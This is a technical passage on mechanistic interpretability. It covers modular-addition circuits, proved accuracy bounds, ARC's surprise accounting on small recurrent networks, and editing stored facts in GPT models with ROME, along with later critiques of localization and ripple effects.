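Not every network trained on modular addition works this way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that Zhong and colleagues (2023) showed that different training settings can lead a network to learn a qualitatively different mechanism. Among networks that use sines and cosines, the number of frequencies is about half the modulus in one-layer networks without attention and far smaller in transformers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular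 Addition* (2026) studies how sine and cosine features arise from random starting weights in two-layer networks without attention.

Someone who has worked out which weights to change in one network can't assume the same edit will work in another, even if both give the same answers.

### Proofs as a judge between explanations

Researchers can also disagree about how a single type of network works. Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Another example is the 120 ways to reorder five objects, since doing one reordering after another always gives a reordering in the same set. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda examined networks that had learned to combine the elements of such groups, and concluded that the networks represent each element by a matrix and in effect multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues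 (2024) studied the same kind of model on the same task and argued for a different algorithm, based on subsets of the group called cosets.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both groups of researchers had missed. The matrices act on a small set of vectors, and all they do to these vectors is exchange them with one another. For the 120 reorderings, one such set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. It follows that an idealised version of the network has a strong symmetry. If the inputs are *x* and *y*, its score for a possible answer *z* depends only on

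*x*⁻¹ ⋆ *z* ⋆ *y*⁻¹,

where ⋆ means combining two elements and *x*⁻¹ is the element that undoes *x*. This is a form of equivariance, the property that let researchers describe ten curve detectors with one account.

The symmetry makes a short proof possible. For any *x* and *y*, the expression equals the element that changes nothing when *z* is the right answer, *x* ⋆ *y*, and the wrong answers give the other 119 elements. In the ideal scores, the right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong one is therefore the same for all 14,400 pairs of inputs, so one calculation covers them all. The proof then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. The real network must be right for every pair where the difference is too small to cancel the lead.

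Wu and colleagues put this into a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is false. A false explanation, however convincing, produces an ideal network that differs greatly from the real one, so the guaranteed accuracy is low.

For the 120 reorderings, the program ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. Wu and colleagues obtained no useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone, which is good evidence that their own explanation contains something the earlier ones lack. This doesn't refute the earlier explanations, because someone might still find a better way to turn them into a proof. Similarly, the low guarantees for the other 55 per cent of networks could mean either that the explanation is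 wrong there or that the proof is too crude.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to assess both the accuracy and the simplicity of any explanation of a network's mechanism. So far people have used them mainly on networks that do arithmetic or something close to it. Besides the reorderings, Wu and colleagues mention a proof by Yip and colleagues (2024) for modular addition. It treats the combined output of many neurons as an approximation to an integral and uses calculus to bound the error.

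### Attempts on language models

In each of these cases, someone had to write the proof by hand for a particular task and design of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to avoid this. A crosscoder is a small extra network that describes the activations of several layers with a single list of features. The proposal is to treat this list as the explanation and to bound, layer by layer, how far the real activations can differ from the description:

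error after a layer ≤ *S* × error before it + new error in this layer,

where *S* is the most that the layer can stretch a difference. The recipe would work for any model that has a crosscoder, but the formula also shows why the bounds deteriorate. If each layer could double a difference, an error of 0.01 would grow to about 10 after ten more layers, even before adding the new errors.

The researchers tried this on a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. The bound guarantees nothing for the whole model, but it does guarantee something within a single block of ordinary neurons. Much of the new error arises when several features act on the same neuron at once, because the neuron's response to them together differs from the sum of its responses to each. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts on average for only 30 per cent of what reaches a neuron.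 Training the crosscoder to avoid such overlaps raised this to 60 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy in describing the activations. This should make future bounds tighter, but the model, though about 4,000 times the size of the largest-number networks, is small next to current language models.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a more limited result about larger models. Researchers often explain a language model by reading features from a simpler stand-in for one of its layers, such as a sparse autoencoder. Ladner and Althoff compute a guaranteed limit on how far the stand-in can differ from the real layer anywhere in a region around a given sentence's activations. In GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the limit for an autoencoder in an early layer was below 1 for each number in the activations, but it rose in later layers. A search for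 bad cases also found larger real differences in later layers, so the rise isn't just a weakness of the proof method.

When they retrained the autoencoder for one middle layer with the guarantee as part of its goal, the limit fell by about 90 per cent. They cannot yet join the guarantees for separate layers into one for the whole model, because one layer's possible outputs extend beyond the region they can verify for the next. Even if they could, the result would show only that the stand-in is faithful near certain sentences, not that the model's answers are correct. For vision models, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searches for circuits with provable guarantees.

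### What a proved accuracy tells an editor

Suppose someone wants to edit one of the largest-number networks and has the cubic proof of its accuracy. The proof guarantees correct answers on 95.3 per cent of the 16.8 million sequences. That leaves about 790,000 without a guarantee, although an average network gets only about 13,000 wrong. The guarantee applies only to the current weights, so it doesn't predict what will happen if they change.

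The explanation behind the proof is more useful for changing the network by hand. According to the explanation, the attention scores rise with the size of a number. An editor who wanted the network to output the smallest number instead of the largest could therefore reverse the sign of all the weights in one of the matrices that compute those scores. The scores would then fall as the numbers rise, and the network would copy the smallest number.

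The explanation also predicts a problem. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, which affects the original task in only about 0.01 per cent of sequences. But the smallest of four numbers lies between 0 and 6 in

1 − (57/64)⁴ ≈ 37 per cent

of sequences, so the edited network could fail on more than a third of its inputs. Even an exact accuracy of 99.9 per cent gives no hint of this, because accuracy on one task says little about parts of the network that the task hardly uses. An editor needs to know about those parts as soon as the edit makes the network rely on them.

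A proof can be more helpful after an edit than before it. Gross and colleagues divide each proof into a general argument that holds for any weights in a network of that design, and a calculation on the weights of one network. An editor could repeat the calculation on the changed weights and obtain a new guarantee, even if the explanation that suggested the edit was wrong. If the edit gave the network a new task, the argument would need adapting, but the researchers expect its central step to work for other tasks that pick one element from a list.

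Proving a model's accuracy this way requires someone to state the correct output for every input. If the task is to find the smallest of four numbers, one sentence is enough. When someone changes a single fact in a language model, the correct outputs include everything the model should still say, and nobody has a way to write all of that down.

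## Tiny networks that still lack a full explanation

The guarantees of Gross and colleagues became so loose because a proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network could interact. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that supported their work, doubts that anyone will prove useful guarantees for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) proposes best estimates instead. To make one, a researcher assumes that the parts of a network are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. Mathematicians reason this way when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, though nobody has proved it.

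The account of the curve detectors already relied on such an assumption. A strict proof would have to show that no other neuron cancels the input from the early curve neurons. The researchers assumed that none did because nobody had found one. An estimate based on such an assumption can be wrong, but it doesn't have to allow for worst cases that never happen. For the largest-number networks, Gabriel Wu's estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

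In January 2026 ARC published *AlgZoo*, a set of networks to try this on. It contains recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC says it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC has also put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 weights, without success.

### Finding the second-largest number

ARC has spent most of its time on networks that output the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For the sequence 0.4, 1.7, −0.2, the answer is position 1. The numbers are random draws from a bell curve centred on 0.

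A recurrent network reads one number at a time and carries a list of activations, its state, from each step to the next. If *h* is the state and *x* is the number just read, each step computes

new *h* = ReLU(*A* *h* + *b* *x*).

After the last number, the network computes a score for each position, *C* *h*, and the position with the highest score is the answer. The grids *A* and *C* and the list *b* hold all the weights. With *d* neurons and *n* numbers, there are *d*² + *d* + *nd* weights.

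| Neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Weights | Accuracy after training | Accuracy of ARC's hand-written network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% (with 22 neurons or more) |

In the smallest case the second-largest number is simply the smaller of two. Call the neurons *p* and *q*, both starting at 0. ARC's hand-written weights give

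new *p* = ReLU(−*p* + *q* + *x*)
new *q* = ReLU(*p* − *q* − *x*)

with a score of *p* − *q* for position 1 and *q* − *p* for position 2. If the numbers are 3 and 1, the first step gives *p* = 3 and *q* = 0. The second gives *p* = ReLU(−3 + 1) = 0 and *q* = ReLU(3 − 1) = 2. The scores are −2 and 2, so the network correctly picks position 2. For any two numbers *x*₁ and *x*₂, the neurons end up holding ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁) and ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), and only the one that matches the right answer is positive.

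The trained network's weights have the same signs but different sizes, and it gets about one sequence in 13,000 wrong. ARC worked out why. As long as the same neurons stay above zero, the second score minus the first follows a formula of the form

*a*₁*x*₁ − *a*₂*x*₂,

with *a*₁ and *a*₂ both positive. There are six such formulas, each valid in one wedge of the plane of possible inputs. In four wedges it is enough to know which coefficient is larger. If *x*₂ > *x*₁ > 0 and *a*₂ > *a*₁, for example, the result is certainly negative, and the network correctly picks position 1.

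The other two wedges contain the line *x*₁ = *x*₂, where the right answer changes, so the coefficients there should be equal. In the trained network they differ by about one part in 2,048. The network therefore switches answers slightly off the line and is wrong in the slivers between. Together the slivers span 1/2,048 of a radian, out of 2π radians in a full circle, so the error rate is about

1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 / 13,000.

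This is very close to the rate ARC measured by running the network.

### Estimating accuracy from the weights

ARC wants every explanation to end in a calculation like this one. Its test has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to deduce an estimate of the network's accuracy from its weights.
2. Count the computation this took.
3. Spend the same computation on running the network on random inputs, and take the share of right answers as a rival estimate.
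4. Compare the squared errors of the two estimates, averaged over many versions of the network.

The explanation is good enough for practical purposes if its estimate does at least as well as the sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that every network has such an explanation.

The first step allows someone to run the network on particular inputs, but not to generalise from them. *ARC's research agenda*, a critique from 2026, cites a rule by ARC's Michael Winer that one should never assume unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour already seen. Suppose an explanation implies only that a network's average output is 0, and someone runs the network on a hundred of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 each time. Sampling would suggest an average close to 1. Under Winer's rule the estimate is only 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the explanation connects those hundred inputs with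 the others.

Sampling is hard to beat on a network this small. If the true accuracy is *p*, the average squared error after *N* runs is *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. For the 432-weight network and 10,000 runs, that is 0.953 × 0.047 / 10,000, or a typical error of 0.2 percentage points. Each run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so a laptop can do all 10,000 runs, about 29 million multiplications, in a moment. For the ten-weight network, however, the explanation took only a handful of operations to reach a precision that would have required tens of thousands of runs.

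An explanation could pass the test simply by including the network's accuracy. To prevent this, ARC suggests adding enough random noise to the weights to change the accuracy noticeably, then checking the accuracy estimates for many of these altered networks. Someone editing a network by hand needs a similar estimate of how well it will work after they change its weights.

The method would be most valuable for rare failures. Suppose a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find one case. Someone who knew the three conditions and knew they were independent could estimate each probability separately, with a few million runs in total, and multiply the results.

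### Counting surprise in bits

Matching sampling doesn't mean that nothing is left to explain. For full understanding ARC uses a stricter measure, surprise accounting, which it introduced in 2024. An event with probability *p* has a surprise of log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit. The measure adds two amounts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise left in the behaviour.

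The first amount is the number of coincidences in the explanation, and the second is how unlikely the behaviour still looks to someone who knows the explanation.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The circuit has eight true-or-false inputs, which allow 256 combinations, and its output is always TRUE. Its two halves receive the same inputs, and their outputs feed into a final gate.

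| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 × log₂(1/0.5) = 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Also, how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also, every AND in one half faces an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

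Without an explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin toss. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four possible inputs, so noting that gate adds 1 bit to the explanation and removes about 150 bits of surprise. Describing the pattern of NOT gates adds 15 bits and removes only slightly more than that. But together with the seven pairs of AND and OR gates, the pattern shows that one half of the network always outputs the opposite of the other, so one of the two is always TRUE and no surprise remains.

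ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. Roughly, training supplied *k* bits if only one in 2ᵏ random settings of the weights would do as well. ARC made one half of the circuit at random, then copied and negated it to make the other half, so it had no reason to expect a total below 23.

For the ten-weight network, ARC counts 14 bits for checking the signs of the weights and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1. It counts another 4 bits for the comparisons in four wedges, and 11 bits for each of the two near-equalities, because 2,048 is 2¹¹. The total is 40 bits, with almost no surprise left over.

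ARC says this "plausibly" matches the optimisation, but it hasn't measured how much optimisation training supplied. The count also depends on what one treats as random. Counting the OR gate as 1 bit assumes that AND and OR were the only options and equally likely. With four equally likely kinds of gate, it would count as 2 bits. The 40 bits are a reasonable tally, but a different baseline would change both sides of the comparison.

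### From 32 weights to 432

Checking one wedge after another won't work for larger networks, because the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the 32-weight network, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries, much as researchers studying InceptionV1 treated curve detectors as rotated copies of one another. Two estimates, which use different amounts of computation, roughly match the results of sampling. ARC is less sure that this amounts to full understanding.

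In the 432-weight network, ARC looked for neurons that depend on few others. Neurons 2 and 4 form a nearly separate pair that keeps track of the largest number so far:

new neuron 2 ≈ ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)
new neuron 4 ≈ ReLU(*x* − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

The sequence 1, 3, 2, 5 shows how this works.

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
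| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 holds how much the latest number exceeds it. Neuron 7 uses both to compute how far the latest number falls short of the maximum. Neurons 6 and 1 do the same for a maximum that leaves out one recent number. This helps because when the largest number is left out, the maximum of the rest is the second-largest.

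ARC extended the idea to a hand-written network that computes all ten of these leave-one-out maxima and is right 99 per cent of the time. The maxima start from 0, so they can't represent a second-largest number below 0. On average, 11 of every 1,024 sequences have such a number, which may explain much of the 1 per cent error rate.

The hand-written network is more accurate than the trained one, but it doesn't explain why the trained one works as well as it does. The hand-written network uses 22 neurons just to form the maxima, and the trained network has only 16 in total, so the trained network must do at least part of the job differently. ARC hasn't matched most of the trained neurons to hand-written ones. Most of the remaining 11 have many strong connections, and the small errors in the approximations above add up as neurons build on one another.

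### What readers found

Two readers discussed the 432-weight network in the comments on ARC's post. One found that the inputs to four of the neurons depend almost entirely on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. A formula using these three quantities accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation, though only about 95 per cent in some subsets. The reader acknowledged that this was far from complete by ARC's standards, because it left out how the network remembers the position of the second-largest number.

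The other reader, Martin Keane, found that ablating almost any neuron sharply reduced accuracy. When he set all but the two largest numbers in each sequence to zero, the network made no errors. Its original 4.7 per cent of errors must therefore depend on the eight smaller numbers.

Keane then described how the network might store positions. Its state moves along a spiral with each step, so the angle reached shows how long ago a number arrived. A smaller shift in the state shows whether the largest or the second-largest number came first. ARC replied that he seemed to be getting close and asked him to turn the argument into an estimate of accuracy. To do that, he would have to deduce from the weights the correlations he had observed by running the network.

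Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each step. Once those are fixed, the remaining steps reduce to a single grid of numbers, but the grid is different for each of the 90 pairs of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy. He wasn't sure that this was what ARC had asked for, and his summary gives no estimate of accuracy. An estimate would have to include the eight smaller numbers, because considering only the two largest implies that the network never fails.

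### Progress since January 2026

ARC's later results concern untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) estimates the average output of ordinary layered networks with random weights. The method starts from the bell-curve distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes the distribution of activations, without running the network on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was more accurate than sampling over a wide range of computing budgets. In some cases it reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the operations.

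Training can make complicated relationships between neurons important, and the method doesn't track these. ARC suspects that an explanation could identify which ones to track, and is working on that. The result doesn't cover recurrent networks either, even with random weights. ARC had predicted in 2025 that those would be much harder, because they reuse the same weights at every step, which can produce more intricate structure.

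ARC has also started a public competition with the contest platform AIcrowd to improve the estimates for random networks. As of late September 2026, ARC's list of posts included no further work on AlgZoo and no solution for the 432-weight network.

### Detail that has no short explanation

Some of what a trained network computes may have no short explanation. In 2023 Stephen Casper challenged readers to recover the secret rule he had used to label a transformer's training data. According to *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn didn't find a short program for the rule, but made a strong case that nobody could feasibly extract one from the network. Casper marked the challenge as solved, with a caveat.

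ARC's criterion allows for such cases. Arbitrary detail can make an explanation long, but it doesn't by itself make one impossible. Suppose a circuit has 100 true-or-false inputs, only ten of which affect the output, and by chance it outputs 1 for 49 per cent of the 1,024 combinations of those ten. ARC would expect an explanation to include the fact that the other 90 inputs don't matter. The explanation needn't give a reason for the 49 per cent, because there is none, and a program can find the figure by trying all 1,024 combinations. Surprise accounting also allows a plain list of memorised facts if no explanation has a lower total.

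Finding the explanation may be the bigger problem. Matolcsi argued in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) that an explanation must divide limited effort between more and less important details, and that nobody knew how to do this. A later reply from ARC's side said that the plan had become more concrete and no longer seemed to need such a division. *Returning to ARC* (2026), by the organisation's new executive director, says good explanations very likely exist for everything networks do, but puts the chance that finding them is not much harder than training the networks below 50%.

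Even if ARC succeeds, a person may not be able to use the result to change weights by hand. ARC expects that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as unreadable, so that only an algorithm could use it. That algorithm could still check an edit that a person proposed on other grounds, provided the algorithm also worked for the edited weights.

An editor may not need the whole explanation. Knowing that attention scores rise with size was enough to make the largest-number network find the smallest number instead, although predicting the new errors took more knowledge. In the ten-weight network, 22 of the 40 bits of explanation cover two near-equalities that just happen to hold. Suppose an editor knows only the other 18 bits and changes the weights so that the coefficients in those two wedges end up 1 per cent apart. All the signs and comparisons the editor knows about could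 still hold, but the error rate would rise twentyfold, to 0.01/2π, or about one in 630. An editor who can accept that error rate can do without more than half of the explanation.

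## Editing a stored fact: moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

People have only partial explanations of language models with billions of weights, but researchers have still edited such models, usually one fact at a time. An ordinary model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". An editor might want it to output "Rome" instead, however someone words the question, without changing what it outputs about other buildings.

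The best-known method for editing a stored fact is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the place where a model recalls a fact, then rewrote the weights there. They meant the method as a test of their explanation of how models recall facts, not as a practical tool for updating models.

### Finding where a model recalls a fact

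Meng and colleagues split a fact into a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (is in the city of) and an object (Seattle). To find the activations that matter for recalling it, they use causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so the model usually predicts something else.
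3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but reset the activations at one token and one layer to their clean values, and let the model compute the rest.

The effect of the restored activations is the probability of "Seattle" in the restoration run minus its probability in the corrupted run. If the effect is large, those activations carry much of the information the model needs to name the city.

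The researchers averaged this effect over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers, completes correctly. The noise lowered the probability of the right word by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single set of activations, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, regained 8.7 of those points. Activations just before the answer also had a strong effect, as expected, since the model computes its answer from them.

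Meng and colleagues then restored only the outputs of the blocks of ordinary neurons, or only those of attention. At the last subject token, restoring the neurons' outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention's recovered 1.6. They had to restore about ten layers at once to get effects this large, because restoring a single block did almost nothing. The model therefore seems to build up the information over many layers.

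The averages also hide exceptions. For "Windows Media Player", the model finds the manufacturer at the word "Windows" rather than at the last word of the name. For "Mitsubishi Electric", the decisive word is "Mitsubishi".

From these results, the researchers proposed that the middle blocks of neurons take in a representation of the subject and output what the model has memorised about it, and that attention then carries this information to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

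### A layer as a table of keys and values

A block of neurons has two grids of weights. The first grid, followed by a function similar to the ReLU, produces the neurons' activations. The second grid, *W*, turns those activations into the block's output. Meng and colleagues call the activations a key, *k*, and the output a value, *v*, so that *v* = *W* *k*. To edit a fact, they look for a new grid *Ŵ* that returns a new value *v*₁ for the subject's key *k*₁ and changes the values of other keys as little as possible.

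An appendix to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* derives the formula. Let the columns of *K* be the other keys and the columns of *V* their values. Assume that training has made *W* the best fit, which means that it gives the smallest total squared difference between *W* *K* and *V*. Setting the derivative of this error to zero gives

*W* *C* = *V* *K*ᵀ, with *C* = *K* *K*ᵀ,

where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. *Ŵ* has to minimise the same error while also satisfying *Ŵ* *k*₁ = *v*₁. This condition adds one term, which contains an unknown column of numbers *Λ*:

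*Ŵ* *C* = *V* *K*ᵀ + *Λ* *k*₁ᵀ.

Subtracting one equation from the other and multiplying by the inverse of *C* leaves

*Ŵ* = *W* + *Λ* (*C*⁻¹ *k*₁)ᵀ.

To find *Λ*, multiply both sides by *k*₁ and set the result equal to *v*₁:

*Λ* = (*v*₁ − *W* *k*₁) / (*k*₁ᵀ *C*⁻¹ *k*₁).

The change to *W* is a single column multiplied by a single row. Mathematicians call such a grid rank one, hence the method's name. The formula also gives *p*, the share of the edited key's change that another key *k* receives:

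*p* = (*k*₁ᵀ *C*⁻¹ *k*) / (*k*₁ᵀ *C*⁻¹ *k*₁).

This *p* is the overlap that Hu and colleagues computed for pairs such as Mayakovsky and Bukovsky.

A two-dimensional example shows how the formula works. Let *W* and *C* both be the identity, the grid that leaves every list of numbers unchanged, so that each key's value is the key itself. Suppose the key (1, 0) stands for the Eiffel Tower and its new value should be (0, 1). The required change is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the formula produces a grid *Ŵ* with the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

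| Key | Overlap *p* | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), an unrelated key | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |
| (0, 1), at right angles to the edited key | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The unrelated key receives 0.6 of the change, (−0.6, 0.6), although nobody wanted to edit it.

In practice *C* is not the identity. Meng and colleagues estimate it from keys that occur in Wikipedia text, which lets the formula protect those keys. Suppose the sample contained (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), once each. Then *C*⁻¹ *k*₁ is (1, −0.75), and the overlap of (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so its value no longer changes. But the overlap of (0, 1), which the sample didn't contain, is now −0.75, and its value moves from (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.25). A real layer has thousands of dimensions, but because of superposition it may handle far more subjects than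 that, and then no choice of *C* can protect them all.

### What the explanation supplies, and what a search supplies

To use the formula, an editor needs numbers for the key and the value. The key is easy to obtain. The method runs the model on the subject's name after each of 50 short random texts and averages the activations at the name's last token.

The value is harder to find, because nobody can write down the list of numbers that means "is in Rome". Instead, a program searches for it in a way that resembles training, adjusting *v*₁ step by step until the model outputs "Rome", with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "The Eiffel Tower is a". The weights change only afterwards, when the formula writes the result into them. So the explanation is enough to choose the layer, the token and the form of the change, but the content has to come from the search. For the curve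 detectors, by contrast, a researcher took every weight from the explanation.

Meng and colleagues tested the method on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements they compiled for this test. They counted how often the model gave the new object a higher probability than the true one for the edited fact and its rewordings. They also counted how often the true object still had the higher probability for similar subjects, which the edit should not change.

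| GPT-2 XL | Edited fact | Rewordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same, with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning either changed the model's answers about similar subjects too or failed to change its answers to reworded prompts. ROME largely avoided both problems. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had worked with a fellow physician and invented the first vaccine. It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy and astrophysics. However, 15 volunteers who compared generated texts tended to find ROME's less fluent than those from the more restricted form of fine-tuning.

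The researchers also tried edits at many combinations of layer and token. The edits worked best in the middle layers at the subject's last token, roughly where tracing had found the largest effects. The researchers took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

### Edits that work in the wrong layer

Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) made the comparison one fact at a time and no longer found the agreement.

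Hase and colleagues used 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. ROME edits layer 6 of the model's 28 layers by default, but for many of the facts the tracing effect peaked elsewhere, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If tracing shows where to edit, edits to layer 6 should work best for facts with a strong tracing effect there. Hase and colleagues measured an edit's success by how much it raised the probability of the new object, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, the correlation between success and the tracing effect was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse for facts with a stronger tracing effect. In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

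They then edited each fact in nine layers and measured how much of the variation in editing success they could predict. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of it, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 per cent. Together they explained 94.8 per cent, so tracing added almost nothing.

Much of the 94.7 per cent probably reflects how badly edits to the last layer work, since average success was above 96 per cent in every other layer tested. Edits work in nearly any layer, whether or not tracing places the fact there, so an editor doesn't have to find one special layer.

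Perhaps inserting a false fact is simply the wrong task for a comparison with tracing. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four others:

- changing the answer to whatever the model outputs when its subject is corrupted;
- erasing a fact, by lowering the probability of the true object;
- amplifying a fact, by raising that probability further;
- forcing the model to give the true object even when noise corrupts the subject, which closely imitates tracing itself.

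They tried each task with ROME, two kinds of fine-tuning, and MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation, leaving 41.5 per cent that tracing could have explained. Adding the tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more, with the largest gain on the task that imitates tracing. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, a second set of facts, and a version of tracing that sets activations to zero. It may not hold for larger models or for knowledge more complicated than short factual statements.

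Hase and colleagues suggest that edits can work in layers that don't seem to hold the fact because information builds up from layer to layer, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute. On this view, many layers could store a fact, but only some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues similarly conjecture that any middle layer would serve. But Hase and colleagues also note that swapping a transformer's layers arbitrarily does great damage, which suggests that it should matter where information enters.

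Tracing did help draw attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows which activations carry a fact while the model runs normally, which is different from showing where a change would be effective.

### How much a successful edit proves

Researchers often find a part of a model that seems responsible for a behaviour, edit it, and take the expected change as confirmation that the part is responsible. For example, if an edit makes a model act as though the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, they may conclude that the edited part encodes the Eiffel Tower. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this inference on truthfulness, using the language model Alpaca-7B.

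The model has 1,024 attention heads, the units within its attention layers. An earlier method trained a simple classifier on each head's activations to tell true answers from false ones, then picked the 16 heads where the classifier did best. Steering those heads made the model's answers more truthful. When Wang and Veitch steered 16 random heads in the same way, the results were much worse, often with no noticeable effect on truthfulness. This looks like good evidence that the 16 chosen heads are special.

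But the method had calculated the steering directions from the same activations it used to choose the heads, so a random head might have failed only because its direction was poor. Wang and Veitch therefore used training to search for the best possible edit to any given set of heads. With the best edits, the 16 chosen heads did about as well as fine-tuning across all the attention layers, but in many cases 16 random heads did too. Wang and Veitch then tested 24 randomly picked heads one at a time and found five that were each as effective alone. The classifier had not done well on any of the five.

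This result shows that watching the 16 chosen heads would be an unsafe way to monitor a model's truthfulness, because changes in other heads can also alter the behaviour. Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit, by itself, shows only that editing that place can change the behaviour. The chosen heads still did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, so they may be special in some other way.

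Truthfulness is a much broader behaviour than recalling one city, and the experiment involved attention heads, whereas ROME edits neurons, so it doesn't show that models spread single facts in the same way. But ROME also finds its new value by searching, and a search can make up for a badly chosen place to edit. That would help to explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in almost any layer.

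### Consequences that don't follow

If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it is also in Italy, and someone who lives in Paris has to travel abroad to see it. Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call such consequences ripple effects. They built a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test whether edited models get these consequences right, and found that prominent editing methods often fail.

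The benchmark covers six logical patterns, some for facts that should change and others for facts that should stay the same. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that models do worst on questions that combine two facts, such as which country the Eiffel Tower's city belongs to. Other researchers tested chains of two, three and four steps and found that performance generally fell as the chains got longer. *ChainEdit* (2025) instead describes logical generalization as the hardest pattern, because a model has to combine the edited fact with its existing chains of reasoning.

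ROME's design explains some of these failures. The edit attaches a new value to the key for the Eiffel Tower, but a question about the famous sights of Rome produces a key for Rome, which the edit did not target. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

Stating the new fact in the prompt, instead of editing the weights, gave the best results on RippleEdits. This suggests that models can work out at least some consequences of a fact given in the prompt, but that changing the weights of one layer doesn't reliably trigger the same reasoning. To help models draw these consequences, later methods such as *RIPPLECOT* add worked reasoning steps to the prompt, while *ChainEdit* uses logical rules to extend an edit to related facts. Someone still has to decide which consequences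 an edit should have. For example, moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome doesn't settle whether Paris still hosted the world's fair for which Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower.

### What happens outside the benchmark

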